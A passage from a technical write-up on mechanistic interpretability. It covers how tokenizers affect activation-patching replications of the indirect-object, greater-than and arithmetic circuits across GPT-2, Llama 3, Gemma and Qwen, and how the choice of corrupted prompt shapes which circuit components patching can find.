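The difference between the first-token scores of Marisa and Marlene is always zero because both names start with " Mar", and no patch at any layer can change that. If the model gives " Mar" a probability of 0.6, then follows it with "isa" 80% of the time and "lene" 10% of the time, it strongly prefers the right name, Marisa, but only the whole-name score shows this. The table uses invented probabilities to compare this pair with one whose first tokens differ.

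| Right name | Wrong name | P(right name) | P(wrong name) | First-token score | Whole-name score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marisa | Marlene | 0.60 × 0.80 | 0.60 × 0.10 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Mary | Emilee | 0.50 | 0.05 × 0.90 | 2.30 | 2.41 |

In the second row, the two scores nearly match. Once the model has produced "Emi", an induction head can copy "lee" from earlier in the prompt, so the second token gives little information about who received the drink.

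Pairs that share a first token also lower the average score, because each one scores zero. If they make up a tenth of the dataset, the mean first-token score is a tenth lower than it would be without them. Faithfulness is unaffected, because the scores of the circuit and the full model shrink by the same fraction. But comparing raw logit differences between models will make a model look worse at IOI if its tokenizer produces more of these pairs.

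Scoring whole names makes such pairs usable, but it changes the task. The choice between "Marisa" and "Marlene" now happens after END, at the appended " Mar". Induction heads there can attend to the tokens that followed " Mar" earlier in the prompt, which are "lene" twice and "isa" once. The score then reflects both the IOI circuit and competition between induction heads, so patches at END may miss much of what determines it. It's better to leave these pairs out. Feucht and colleagues did the same in their word-list tasks, where they scored only the first token and excluded pairs of words that shared it.

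With those pairs gone, the first-token score is the better main measure for patching, because the model makes the relevant choice at END. The whole-name score is a useful check that a high first-token score isn't due to other words with the same beginning, such as "Marvin". Two precautions apply to it:

- Don't divide by the number of tokens. If "Mary" has a probability of 0.1 and "Emilee" has 0.05 × 0.9, "Mary" is more than twice as likely. Yet the average log-probability per token is −2.30 for "Mary" and −1.55 for "Emilee", so the preference appears to reverse.
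- Leave out pairs in which one name begins with the whole of the other. If "Maryanne" splits into Mary·anne, the probability of " Mary" includes the cases where the model goes on to write "Maryanne".

Mueller and colleagues used a third method for arithmetic answers in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, where a number takes several tokens. They let the model generate as many tokens as the right answer has digits and checked for an exact match. An exact match works for measuring accuracy but is too coarse for patching, since a patch that halves the model's preference without changing its answer would count as having no effect.

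### Which names a single-token filter selects

A single-token filter favours names that are common in the tokenizer's training text. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) examined 5,748 first names from US voter files and found that white and male names were the most likely to be single tokens in BERT's tokenizer, with a similar pattern in GPT-2's. Asian names were also often single tokens in GPT-2's tokenizer. An and Rudinger attribute this to the names' short length, which averages 4.4 characters, compared with about 6.4 for Hispanic names and 6.5 for Black names.

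An and Rudinger wanted up to 30 names for each combination of race, gender and token count. For GPT-2, they found 30 one-token names for White women but only 12 for Black women, 10 for Asian women and 8 for Hispanic women. They report that GPT-2 splits "Nancy" into N·ancy, with no space before the first piece, which suggests that they encoded each name in isolation. Their counts may therefore understate how many one-token names are available for IOI, since some of the names they counted as split may be single tokens after a space.

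Nayeem and Rafiei found a similar imbalance in newer tokenizers. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 49.8% of male names were a single token in at least one of the 12 tokenizers, compared with 25.7% of female names. The share ranged from 64.8% for White men's names to 12.1% for Black women's names. Frequency and length explain only part of this imbalance. After adjusting for both, the odds of being a single token were still 3.36 times as high for male names as for female names, and 0.42 times as high for Black names as for White names.

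This matters for IOI because models are more likely to choose some names than others. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models to fill a blank with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models tended to choose names that were popular, older, White and less stereotypically male, and gender had the largest effect. The IOI score also compares two names, so a general bias toward one of them can raise or lower the score.

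Exchanging the names' roles removes the simplest form of this bias. Let T be the part of the logit difference that comes from doing the task, and let b(A) and b(B) be the model's general preferences for names A and B. If these simply add up, then:

- with A as the indirect object, LD = T + b(A) − b(B)
- with B as the indirect object, LD = T + b(B) − b(A)

The average of the two is T. Random sampling balances the roles only approximately, so generating every pair both ways is worthwhile, especially with a short list. Balancing the roles doesn't help if the model performs the task itself differently for different names. The experimenter can check for that by reporting results separately by gender and by name frequency.

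### What the filter leaves untested

Only 4.6% of the names in Nayeem and Rafiei's full list are a single token in any of the 12 tokenizers. These names include many of the most common ones, so they cover a much larger share of people than of names. A circuit found with them is evidence about how a model handles common one-token names, but it doesn't establish that the model detects or copies a repeated "Emilee" through the same circuit.

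Models may process one-token names differently from longer ones. An and Rudinger fine-tuned models to answer multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which wrong answers the models chose for each name. These choices differed between one-token and longer names even within the same race and gender, though the difference was less clear in GPT-2 than in BERT.

Nayeem and Rafiei examined the internals of newer models. They paired one-token names with names of two or three tokens, matching them on race, gender, frequency and length, and asked the models for an adjective describing each person. At an intermediate layer, Qwen3-4B gave more weight to the adjectives relevant to the task when the name was one token. The gap was much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Ministral 3 3B it reversed for one of the four tasks. They couldn't measure how often each name appeared in each model's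 training data, so token count may not be the cause. Neither study tested IOI.

The same kind of matching would work for IOI. The experimenter would put one-token and two-token names of similar frequency and demographic group into the same templates, with no two names in a prompt sharing a token. Keeping all the longer names at two tokens aligns the positions, although *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) handles unequal lengths by grouping tokens into spans.

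The first model to test is GPT-2 small, because its circuit for one-token names is already known. The 26 heads in that circuit keep 87% of the logit difference on one-token names. If they keep much less on matched two-token names, a poor result with two-token names in a new model is not evidence that the model lacks GPT-2's circuit.

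## Rebuilding greater-than and arithmetic prompts

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* reports that GPT-2 small completed 100% of the original greater-than prompts correctly, while Llama-3-8B completed 0.0%. Llama-3-8B scored above 70% on IOI.

The paper attributes this failure to the tokenizer. Llama 3 splits 1732 into 173·2, but the prompt stops after "17", a two-digit token. The model was presumably never trained on such a token followed by another two-digit number, so it produces whitespace and gives the right answers a low probability. The tokenizer's digit rule supports this explanation, because a two-digit token always ends its number, which means "to the year 17" already contains a complete year.

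Checking prompt lengths would not have revealed the problem. GPT-2 and Llama 3 both use two tokens for each of these years, so the prompts are aligned within each model.

If accuracy is zero, the prompts don't elicit the behaviour, so there is no behaviour for patching to explain. The code would still return numbers. If the hundred two-digit tokens have a combined probability of 0.002, the probability difference must lie between −0.002 and 0.002. Calculating faithfulness means dividing by that difference, so the result would mostly reflect noise. An experimenter who skipped the accuracy check could conclude that Llama 3 lacks GPT-2's circuit.

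The zero is not evidence that Llama 3 can't compare years. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B whether one four-digit number was greater than another, and it preferred the right answer 98.1% of the time. Instruction tuning may have helped, but guessing would score only about 50%, so the tuned model must be able to compare four-digit numbers.

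It is better to rebuild the failed prompts than to rescale the two-digit probabilities to sum to one. Llama 3 might rank later years higher after rescaling, but that ranking would come from a token sequence that never occurs in ordinary text.

### The year 1732 in three splits

A rebuilt prompt has to stop where the target model's tokenizer places a token boundary in the end year, so the next token may determine only some of the remaining digits. The table assumes the model goes on to write a four-digit year.

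| Split of 1732 | Prompt ends with | Certainly valid | Certainly invalid | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17·32 (GPT-2) | "to the year 17" | 33 to 99 | 00 to 32 | none |
| 173·2 (Llama 3) | "to the year" plus a space | 174 to 999 | 100 to 172 | 173 |
| 1·7·3·2 (Gemma, Qwen2.5) | "to the year 17" | 4 to 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 |

The undecided token stands for the years 1730 to 1739, only some of which come after 1732. The experimenter therefore appends it to the prompt, runs a second forward pass, and reads the probabilities of the last digit. Digits 3 to 9 are valid, and 0 to 2 are invalid.

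For a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits, let the start year end in the digits a and b, so that a = 3 and b = 2 for 1732. Let p(d) be the probability of the digit d after "17", and p(e | a) the probability of the digit e once a has been appended. Then

P(valid) = [Σ p(d) for d > a] + p(a) × [Σ p(e | a) for e > b]

P(invalid) = [Σ p(d) for d < a] + p(a) × [Σ p(e | a) for e ≤ b]

and the probability difference is P(valid) − P(invalid). The same formulas work for Llama 3 if a is the three-digit block 173 and d runs over the other three-digit blocks.

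Suppose a model gives the digits 4 to 9 a combined probability of 0.5, the digits 0 to 2 a combined 0.1, and the digit 3, which leaves the comparison undecided, 0.4. After the 3, it gives valid last digits a probability of 0.9. P(valid) is then 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86, P(invalid) is 0.14, and the score is 0.72. Code that skipped the second pass would report 0.8 if it counted the 3 as valid, 0.4 if it ignored the 3, and 0.0 if it counted the 3 as invalid.

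The undecided token is likely to have a high probability. Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2's probabilities fall off 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because of how long wars and dynasties last in its training text. A model with a similar pattern will put much of its probability on the decade of the start year.

Induction heads could raise it further. In GPT-2, the circuit's heads promote YY more than any other token, and the MLPs then promote later years. With a single-digit tokenizer, the prompt ends in "7", which appeared earlier followed by "3". With Llama 3's tokenizer, it ends in a space, which appeared earlier followed by "173". Heads that work as they do in GPT-2 would therefore promote the token that the first pass can't classify.

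A single run on the longer prompt gives both sets of probabilities, because the appended token can't affect the logits at earlier positions. When patching, reporting the two parts of the score separately helps. The model predicts the last digit one position later than the rest, so a patch at END may change the first prediction and leave the second almost intact.

Cutoff sharpness, which compares the years just above and just below the start year, also needs the second pass. For 1732 it becomes p(3) × [p(3 | 3) − p(1 | 3)]. If the start year ends in 0 or 9, the years on either side of it fall in different decades, so each decade needs its own appended token.

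The Llama 3 prompt also differs from the others because it doesn't supply the century, so a model could earn credit for 180, the start of the 1800s, by comparing only centuries. To match the original task, the experimenter can consider only the blocks 170 to 179 and rescale their probabilities to sum to one.

Ending the prompt later, at "to the year 173", avoids the second pass for Llama 3 and for single-digit tokenizers. If the start year ends in 2, the next digit is valid from 3 to 9 and invalid from 0 to 2. This version tests much less, because the prompt includes the decade and the model only has to compare last digits. The dataset must exclude start years ending in 9, because they leave no valid answer.

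The digit rules also remove the original reason for leaving out years like 1945, which is a single token in GPT-2. Llama 3 and the single-digit tokenizers each split 1945 the same way they split 1732. However, a back-port control on GPT-2 can only use years that GPT-2 splits after the century.

Single-digit tokenizers add a complication because a year can contain the same token twice. The years 1774 and 1727 each contain "7" twice, so an induction head at the prompt's final "7" has two earlier matches. The experimenter can leave such years out or report them separately.

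### Replacing 32 with 01

Replacing YY with 01 to make the corrupted prompt changes one token in GPT-2 and two in the other splits.

| Tokenizer | Clean start year | Corrupted start year | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 17·32 | 17·01 | 1 |
| Llama 3 | 173·2 | 170·1 | 2 |
| Gemma, Qwen2.5 | 1·7·3·2 | 1·7·0·1 | 2 |

Patching only one of the two changed positions creates a year that is in neither prompt. Before the first layer, patching only the last digit turns 1732 into 1731, which makes only one more end year valid. Patching only the tens digit turns 1732 into 1702, which has nearly the same effect as patching both.

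This can make a circuit appear to be missing. In GPT-2, the circuit's heads attend to the second token of the start year, YY. In Llama 3, a script that patches the second token changes only the last digit, so it will find almost no effect in the early layers, even if the model compares years just as GPT-2 does. The effect may be larger in later layers, where the last digit's position can also hold information about the earlier digits. Patching both positions together restores the comparison with GPT-2.

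The number of changed tokens also varies within the dataset. Replacing 1705 or 1731 with 1701 changes one token in every split. Across the 97 endings from 02 to 98, replacing the ending with 01 changes two tokens in 80 cases and one token in 17, both in Llama 3 and in single-digit tokenizers. An average over all start years would mix one-token and two-token changes.

### Keeping only years that split alike

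The prompt can stay as it is if every tokenizer in the study splits the chosen years after the century. Xu used such years for Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The 500 prompts combine 23 nouns, the century prefixes 14 to 18 and start years ending in 02 to 88. (The paper counts six centuries, but that range contains five.) Xu dropped the years that begin with 19 because all three tokenizers merge them into single tokens.

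With the original format, all three models had 99.6% accuracy, meaning their most probable next token was almost always a two-digit number above the start year.

This is weaker evidence that the model compares years than it sounds, because a model that always answered "99" would score 100%, and picking two-digit numbers at random would score about 54%. Xu also reports that the average logit was 4.3 to 5.0 higher for later years than for earlier ones, but a general preference for large numbers could produce that gap. Measuring cutoff sharpness would distinguish the two explanations. Xu's ablations also help distinguish them, since removing heads that attend to the start year sharply reduced accuracy in Pythia.

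Xu's method depends on tokenizers that leave digit grouping to byte-pair encoding, so it doesn't work with Llama 3, Gemma or Qwen2.5, which never split a four-digit year after the century. Looking for years that GPT-2 splits the way these newer tokenizers do doesn't help much either. GPT-2 splits 2251 into 225·1, as Llama 3 would, but 2251 is too late to be the start year of a historical war. And because GPT-2 has a token for every pair of digits, it never splits a year into four single digits, as Gemma and Qwen2.5 do.

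If the dataset only has to work for Llama 3, three-digit years would preserve more of the original design. Llama 3 encodes 732 as one token, so the start year stays at one position in the prompt "The war lasted from the year 732 to the year", followed by a space. Replacing 732 with 701 changes only that token, and each valid answer from 733 to 999 can be scored in one forward pass. A lower token such as 174 could also begin the year 1740, but a war lasting from 732 to 1740 is implausible. Three-digit years are much rarer in text than four-digit ones, so the experimenter should check the model's accuracy before patching.

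### Turning the comparison into a yes-or-no question

Bhardia and colleagues abandoned the year format. Their main experiments, on Qwen2.5-3B, used prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the logits of " Yes" and " No". They wanted to find a circuit that computes a true-or-false answer and expected the year format to produce induction-like behaviour instead. For patching, they made the corrupted prompt by swapping the two numbers in a clean prompt whose answer was yes.

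This format avoids most of the tokenizer problems. Each answer is one token in every model tested, and the prompt doesn't stop inside a number. All six models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, scored at least 98% on 1,000 random prompts.

In Qwen2.5-3B, patching clean activations into the corrupted run pointed to two attention heads in layer 24. Head 24.5 restored 37% of the effect and head 24.7 restored 20%, and no other head restored more than about 7%. The same two heads restored the most with both two-digit and eight-digit numbers. In a projection of the model's internal vectors onto their two main directions of variation, yes and no prompts overlapped in the input to layer 24 but separated clearly in the input to layer 25, which suggests that these heads produce the signal that distinguishes them.

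The same question still occupies different token positions in different models. The largest early effects came from the first token of each number, at positions 3 and 9 in Qwen2.5-7B and positions 3 and 7 in Llama 3. With a beginning-of-sequence token at position 0 and a separate space token before each number, the second number starts two positions later in Qwen because Qwen splits the first number into four tokens and Llama splits it into two.

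Llama 3's first token also contains more information than Qwen's. For two random numbers between 1000 and 9999, the first digits differ about 89% of the time, which is enough to determine the larger number. Llama 3's first token holds three digits, and these differ 99.9% of the time. Llama 3 can therefore answer almost every question by comparing the first token of each number, whereas Qwen sometimes needs the later digits. In the original greater-than task, both years are always in the same century, so the first digit never determines the answer.

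Bhardia and colleagues found similar circuits in the other Qwen models. They concluded that Llama 3 and Gemma 2 spread the comparison across more components, because yes and no prompts separated several layers earlier or more gradually in those models. Differences in number tokenization can't fully explain this result, because Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits just as Qwen does.

The claim that no head stands out in Llama 3 is less convincing. Llama 3's top head restored 23% of the effect and the next restored 9%, a wider gap than in Qwen2.5-7B, where the top two restored 22% and 13%. The earlier separation of yes and no prompts is stronger evidence that Llama 3 and Qwen differ.

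### Arithmetic with one-token numbers

The simplest arithmetic prompts use only single-token numbers. Rai and colleagues applied this restriction to both the operands and the results in prompts such as "10 + 50 =". In Llama 3, every number up to 999 is a single token, so all sums of two-digit numbers can be used.

The same restriction removes nearly all the addition problems for Gemma and Qwen2.5. Only the numbers 0 to 9 are single tokens in these models, so of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, just the 55 with a single-digit sum remain. None of these sums involves a carry, so the dataset can't test whether the model carries a one. A circuit found with it could also differ from Llama 3's simply because the problems are easier.

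### Arithmetic answers with several tokens

Mueller and colleagues kept the two-digit problems in MIB and scored Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 by exact match, having each model generate one token for each digit of the right answer.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37% | 29% |
| GPT-2 small | 0% | 10% |

These models differ greatly in size, so the table can't isolate the effect of the tokenizer. The scoring also slightly favors single-digit tokenizers, because it stops the model at the length of the correct answer. If the answer is 14 and the model would have written 141, the output still counts as correct. Llama 3 can't make this mistake with the token for 14, because a two-digit token always ends its number.

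Mueller and colleagues used only Llama 3.1 for the arithmetic part of MIB's circuit comparison. They left out Gemma and Qwen because those models give each digit its own token.

Patching requires a graded score, and the choice of wrong answer determines which digit the score measures. Suppose the clean problem is 27 + 64 = 91 and the corrupted problem is 27 + 61 = 88. With single-digit tokens, the score at the end of the prompt is logit("9") − logit("8"). The tens digits of the operands add up to 8 in both problems, so this score measures whether the model has carried a one. If the corrupted problem is instead 28 + 64 = 92, both answers begin with 9, so the score is always zero and the experimenter has to append the 9 to the prompt and compare the logits of "1" and "2".

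In Llama 3.1, the score for the first pair is logit("91") − logit("88"), which combines both digits. A patch that removed only the carry would push the model towards 81, because the last digit would stay the same. The score would include the fall in the logit for 91 but not the rise in the logit for 81. The same change to the model's calculation could therefore look smaller in Llama 3.1 than in Qwen2.5, unless the experimenter also tracks 81.

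Mueller and colleagues looked for a representation of the carry in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In one example, they run the model on 17 + 25, which involves a carry, and replace the part of a hidden vector that might represent the carry with its value from 30 + 47, which involves none. If they have found the right part, the answer should drop from 42 to 32. The best version of this test succeeded 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 and 44% in Gemma 2. They describe the Gemma result as chance level and the Llama result as only a faint sign of success.

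They think tokenization probably explains the gap, since only Llama 3.1 represents a multi-digit number as one token. This is plausible but untested. Llama 3.1 is also four times as large, although the comparison included only problems that each model had answered correctly. They add that neither model may have a separate carry variable.

### When a redesigned task still tests the original hypothesis

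Testing Hanna and colleagues' account of year completion in another model requires a task that gives the start year, has the model produce the end year, and counts all later years in the score. The rebuilt prompts for Llama 3 and for single-digit tokenizers meet these conditions, although some need a second pass.

The yes-or-no question supplies both numbers, and the model chooses between two words, so it doesn't have to promote a range of later years. A model could have GPT-2's circuit for completing years and still answer these questions using a different mechanism. The heads in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B are therefore evidence about how Qwen compares two given numbers, not about whether other models complete years as GPT-2 does.

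A task with different wording can still qualify. Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses its greater-than circuit in several related tasks. But the circuit can change when the wording does. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, including IOI and addition, that kept the task the same but changed its syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others within the same model. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one worked on the other's prompts in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

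Addition was more stable than most tasks. All five of its pairs transferred in at least one direction, and three transferred in both. Rai and colleagues did not test greater-than, so how sensitive that circuit is to wording is still unknown. Until that is measured, a new circuit in Llama 3 could be due to the new prompt as easily as the new model.

The back-port control can separate the two. The Llama 3 prompt transfers to GPT-2 without the extra space, ending at "to the year". GPT-2's next token is often a century such as " 17", which leaves the comparison undecided. Appending that token for the second pass recreates the original greater-than prompt exactly. The experimenter can then check whether the known circuit also accounts for GPT-2's choice in the first pass.

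The yes-or-no question may not allow such a control, because GPT-2 small may be unable to answer it. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, while the smallest model that Bhardia and colleagues tested has 1.7 billion. If GPT-2 small can't answer the question, a circuit found in a larger model using that question can't count as either a successful or a failed replication of GPT-2 small's circuit.

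## Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching can find only components whose activations differ between the clean and corrupted prompts. Copying an identical activation from one run to the other changes nothing, however much the model relies on that component. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore limits which parts of a circuit an experiment can find.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the model represents the language, but may miss the components that recall the city. In their example about national leaders, patching finds components that distinguish Angela Merkel from Joe Biden. It misses components that establish that the answer is a country, because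 the model uses them in the same way on both prompts.

### Four corruptions of one sentence

In this example, the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". The table shows four ways to corrupt the prompt. The last column gives the expected logit difference on the corrupted prompt, still measured as "Mary" minus "John".

| Change | Corrupted prompt | Right answer | Expected logit difference |
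|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object replaces S2 | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | Negative, about as large as on the clean prompt |
| New name replaces S2 | When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | None | Near zero on average |
| Three new names | When Alice and Tom went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | None | Near zero on average |
| First two names change order | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Positive, as on the clean prompt |

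Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reverses the answer by changing one token. The duplicate-token heads now match the giver to the first name instead of the second. The S-inhibition heads transmit the subject's identity and position, and both signals reverse. When Wang and colleagues patched these heads' outputs from such prompts into the clean run, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. The name movers should also respond strongly, because they copy "Mary" in one run and "John" in the other. A component that only detects a repeated name has almost no measured effect, because both prompts repeat a name.

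The previous-token heads write S1's identity into the next position, S1+1 ("went"). The prompts don't diverge until S2, so patching at S1+1 has exactly zero effect and can't detect these heads.

Replacing the second "John" with "Bob" removes the repetition. The duplicate-token and induction heads have no earlier copy of the name to match, so the S-inhibition heads receive no signal about a repeated name and the name movers no longer favor "Mary". Patching now also detects components that respond to a repeat of any name. It still doesn't detect the previous-token heads at S1+1, because the first clause hasn't changed. Patching effects should be about half as large as with the previous corruption, since the logit difference falls to around zero instead of reversing.

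With three new names, "went" follows a different name in each run, so the previous-token heads now become visible. The name movers differ in both what they copy and where they attend. The drawback is that every representation of a name also differs, so a component that merely stores "Mary" near the start of the sentence shows up along with those that compute who should receive the drink. Only processing that depends on neither the particular names nor the repetition, such as recognising the template's grammar, stays hidden.

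Swapping the first two names reverses only the position signal and keeps the answer the same. The name movers copy "Mary" in both runs, so patching their outputs should have very little effect, even though they write the answer. Patching the S-inhibition heads has a large effect, as Wang and colleagues found, because the reversed signal steers the name movers away from "Mary" in the clean run. The experiment won't detect a head that carries only the subject's identity, since John is the subject in both prompts.

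With this corruption, both prompts have the same right answer, so there is no behaviour to restore, and a score that divides by the gap between the two runs has a denominator of almost zero. It is useful for testing whether a particular head carries position, but a poor choice for a first search. In Heimersheim and Nanda's table of corruptions, the example given for it shows a different corruption. The label describes changing the names' positions without changing who is the subject, but the example exchanges "John" and "Mary" in all three slots, which keeps every role in place and makes the other name the right answer.

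### Two designs called ABC

Researchers often call a corrupted prompt "ABC" when its three name slots hold three different names. The first two names may or may not match those in the clean prompt. Wang and colleagues replace all three names with unrelated ones. Mueller and colleagues replace only the second mention of the subject. In their clean example, Nick and John spend time at a car dealership before Nick offers someone a nail, and the ABC version changes the second "Nick" to "Bob".

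Rai and colleagues also replace only S2, but wrongly describe this as Wang and colleagues' canonical ABC variant. A reader who relied on that description would think the two papers used the same contrast.

Suppose two teams run the same copy of GPT-2 small on the same clean prompts but corrupt them differently. The first replaces the names with three new ones and, like Wang and colleagues, finds that heads 2.2 and 4.11 write the subject's identity into S1+1 for the induction heads to match. The second replaces only S2, finds no effect at S1+1, and could conclude that the model detects repeated names without previous-token heads. If the second team had studied Llama instead, the same result would look like a difference between model families.

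Automated methods have the same limitation. Edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that Mueller and colleagues include in their benchmark, scores a connection by multiplying the difference between the two runs' activations by a gradient. When only S2 changes, the activations at S1+1 are the same in both runs, so the score there is zero.

Measuring faithfulness won't reveal the omission if the experimenter uses the same corrupted prompts to replace everything outside the circuit. At S1+1, the missing heads' replacement outputs are identical to the originals, so leaving those heads out changes nothing at that position. The circuit can therefore score well even if it lacks a step that the model uses.

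The two designs should give the same averages when the experimenter averages activations over many ABC prompts from one template, as Wang and colleagues did when removing heads. Both designs produce sentences with three different random names, and the average doesn't depend on which clean prompt each sentence came from. The distinction matters when each corrupted prompt supplies activations to its own clean partner.

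An ABC prompt also has no right answer, so the experimenter has to choose which wrong name to score against "Mary". Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing one of the original names with a random one can change the task from producing the indirect object to choosing it over a random name. If the score compares "Mary" with "Bob", a head that raises every name in the clean prompt gets credit, because "Bob" isn't in that prompt. The same head gets no credit when the comparison is with "John", so two studies can use identical prompts and get different results for it.

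### The eight counterfactuals in MIB

Mueller and colleagues argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task. They therefore fix the counterfactuals for every prompt in MIB, including eight for each IOI prompt, so that everyone who compares methods on the benchmark uses the same contrasts.

The table uses their example, in which Nick is the subject and John is the indirect object. The last three columns come from Wang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small. They show how patching the S-inhibition heads from each kind of prompt affects the two S-inhibition signals and the logit difference. Without patching, the logit difference was 3.55.

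| MIB counterfactual | Names in order | Right answer | Identity signal | Position signal | Patched score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Nick, John, Bob | None | – | – | – |
| Random names | Max, Fred, Max | Fred | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| IO and S1 flip | John, Nick, Nick | John | Original | Reversed | −0.99 |
| IO and S2 flip | Nick, John, John | Nick | Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |
| Both flips | John, Nick, John | Nick | Reversed | Original | 1.77 |
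| Random names, IO and S1 flip | Fred, Max, Max | Fred | Unrelated | Reversed | −1.96 |
| Random names, IO and S2 flip | Max, Fred, Fred | Max | Unrelated | Reversed | −1.96 |
| Random names, both flips | Fred, Max, Fred | Max | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |

The eight counterfactuals contain only six different contrasts. Once the names are random, "Max, Fred, Max" and "Fred, Max, Fred" have the same structure, and so do the two random-name prompts with a single flip. Running both prompts in either pair gives a second sample of the same contrast, which helps estimate noise but doesn't test anything new.

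The scores range from 2.45 to −3.16, although the model, the heads and the clean prompts were the same. A researcher who patched only from prompts with random names and the original order would see the score fall by about a third, from 3.55 to 2.45, and might rate the S-inhibition heads as moderately important. Patching from the IO and S2 flip reverses the model's preference almost completely.

The part of MIB that compares circuits uses ABC as the counterfactual. The part that looks for individual variables inside a model uses the two flips and their combination, which between them reverse the position signal alone, both signals, and the identity signal alone. A circuit from the first part and a variable from the second therefore answer different questions about IOI.

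### Four corruptions in a protein model

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of corruption changes a circuit. They studied ESM-3, a protein language model whose tokens are amino acids. Each input contained a segment that occurred twice, either exactly or with some mutations. They hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model had to recover it using the other copy. Induction heads, which are also part of GPT-2's IOI circuit, help by attending to the matching position in the other copy.

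To make a corrupted sequence, the authors damaged the copy that the model would consult. They compared circuits from four strategies:

- replacing every amino acid with the one that evolution most readily substitutes for it, according to a standard table called BLOSUM62
- replacing half of them with the least likely substitutes
- shuffling the segment
- replacing the whole segment with mask tokens

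They first checked that each corruption made the model's predictions much worse. Applying the same corruption to a control segment at the same distance on the other side of the hidden amino acid did far less harm, so the effect came from breaking the repeat rather than from disturbing the sequence in general. Versions that corrupted only 20% of the segment had a weaker effect, and they did not use these for the circuit comparison.

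For each strategy, they then looked for a small set of attention heads and MLPs that kept 85% of the model's performance. Replacing every amino acid with its most likely substitute gave the smallest circuits, with about 17% of the model's components for repeats with mutations. These circuits were largely contained in those from the other strategies, as measured by cross-recall. They also tested each circuit with corruptions other than the one used to find it (cross-faithfulness), and faithfulness remained comparable, even for the small circuits.

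The overlap extended to individual neurons. Of the neurons that Pomerants and colleagues found using likely substitutes, 83.29% also appeared when they shuffled the segment instead. Among neurons that respond to biological categories, such as groups of similar amino acids, the share was 73.5%. They conclude that the choice of corruption affects a circuit's size more than it affects the underlying mechanism.

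This result probably carries over to text models when the corruptions are variations on one contrast. All four strategies remove the same information from the same place, much as replacing S2 with either "Bob" or "Fred" removes the repetition. None of them works like the name-order corruption in IOI, which keeps the repeat and the answer but changes a signal about position. The study therefore gives little reason to expect two corruptions that change different information to produce the same circuit.

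ESM-3's architecture is another reason for caution. The model attends in both directions, so corrupting one copy can affect activations anywhere in the sequence, and ESM-3 has no equivalent of the blind spot at S1+1.

Evidence from text models is more mixed. *CircuitSteer* (2026) varied the comparison prompts for Gemma 2 2B while keeping the target prompts and all settings fixed. The method builds circuits from learned features and uses them to steer the model. Although this is not a patching experiment on matched pairs, it also depends on a contrast between prompts. On a task about toxic text, switching the comparison prompts to general web text produced a circuit whose edge overlap with the original was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical circuits. The steering vectors and their effects on the model were still similar. This partly agrees with the protein study, since the circuit's effects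 changed less than its components did.

Too many differences between the original and corrupted prompts can hide a circuit just as effectively as too few. On a second task, which measured whether the model flatters the user in multiple-choice answers, unrelated comparison text made the discovery method fail altogether. *CircuitSteer* attributes the failure to format. The comparison text had no multiple-choice questions, so the method could not separate features for flattery from features for answering such questions.

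### Moving a corruption to the target model

The rebuilt prompts have to keep the original contrast, even if the words change. Before changing any prompts, the experimenter should write the contrast down as a statement, such as "the giver's name has occurred before, or it has not", so that they can check any new pair of prompts against it. In the greater-than task, for example, the 01 start year makes nearly every end year valid, and a rebuilt prompt needs to keep that property whatever tokens it uses.

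Rai and colleagues had to do this when they extended IOI to three people. In their clean prompt, Mary, John and Sam go to the store, John and Mary give someone a drink, and the answer is "Sam". Replacing one giver's name, as in ordinary IOI, would leave the other giver's name repeated, so they replaced both. This changes more words but preserves the contrast between repeated and unrepeated names.

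Wording can affect which circuit is found, so it shouldn't change more than the tokenizer requires. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of one task, written in different templates, and concluded that different templates trigger different circuits. Some of that variation may come from working with single examples. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) found an IOI prompt on which a standard method failed to find a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small, although circuits from paraphrases of the prompt worked on it. They attribute such failures partly to noise in the gradients. An experimenter who has to reword a template should therefore reword the clean and corrupted prompts together and average over many pairs.

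The two prompts also need the same number of tokens, since patching copies activations from one position to the same position. Prompts of unequal length need the alignment methods in the next section. The simplest approach is to discard pairs whose lengths differ. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) generates a clean prompt, corrupts it, and keeps the pair only if the prompts have identical structure, trying up to ten times for each pair it needs. The number of rejected pairs is worth reporting, because a filter that discards most names also changes which names the experiment tests.

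Equal length doesn't guarantee that the positions match. If "Emilee" is two tokens and "John" is one, exchanging them in the first clause keeps the prompt's total length but moves "and" by one position:

- Emi·lee·and·John
- John·and·Emi·lee

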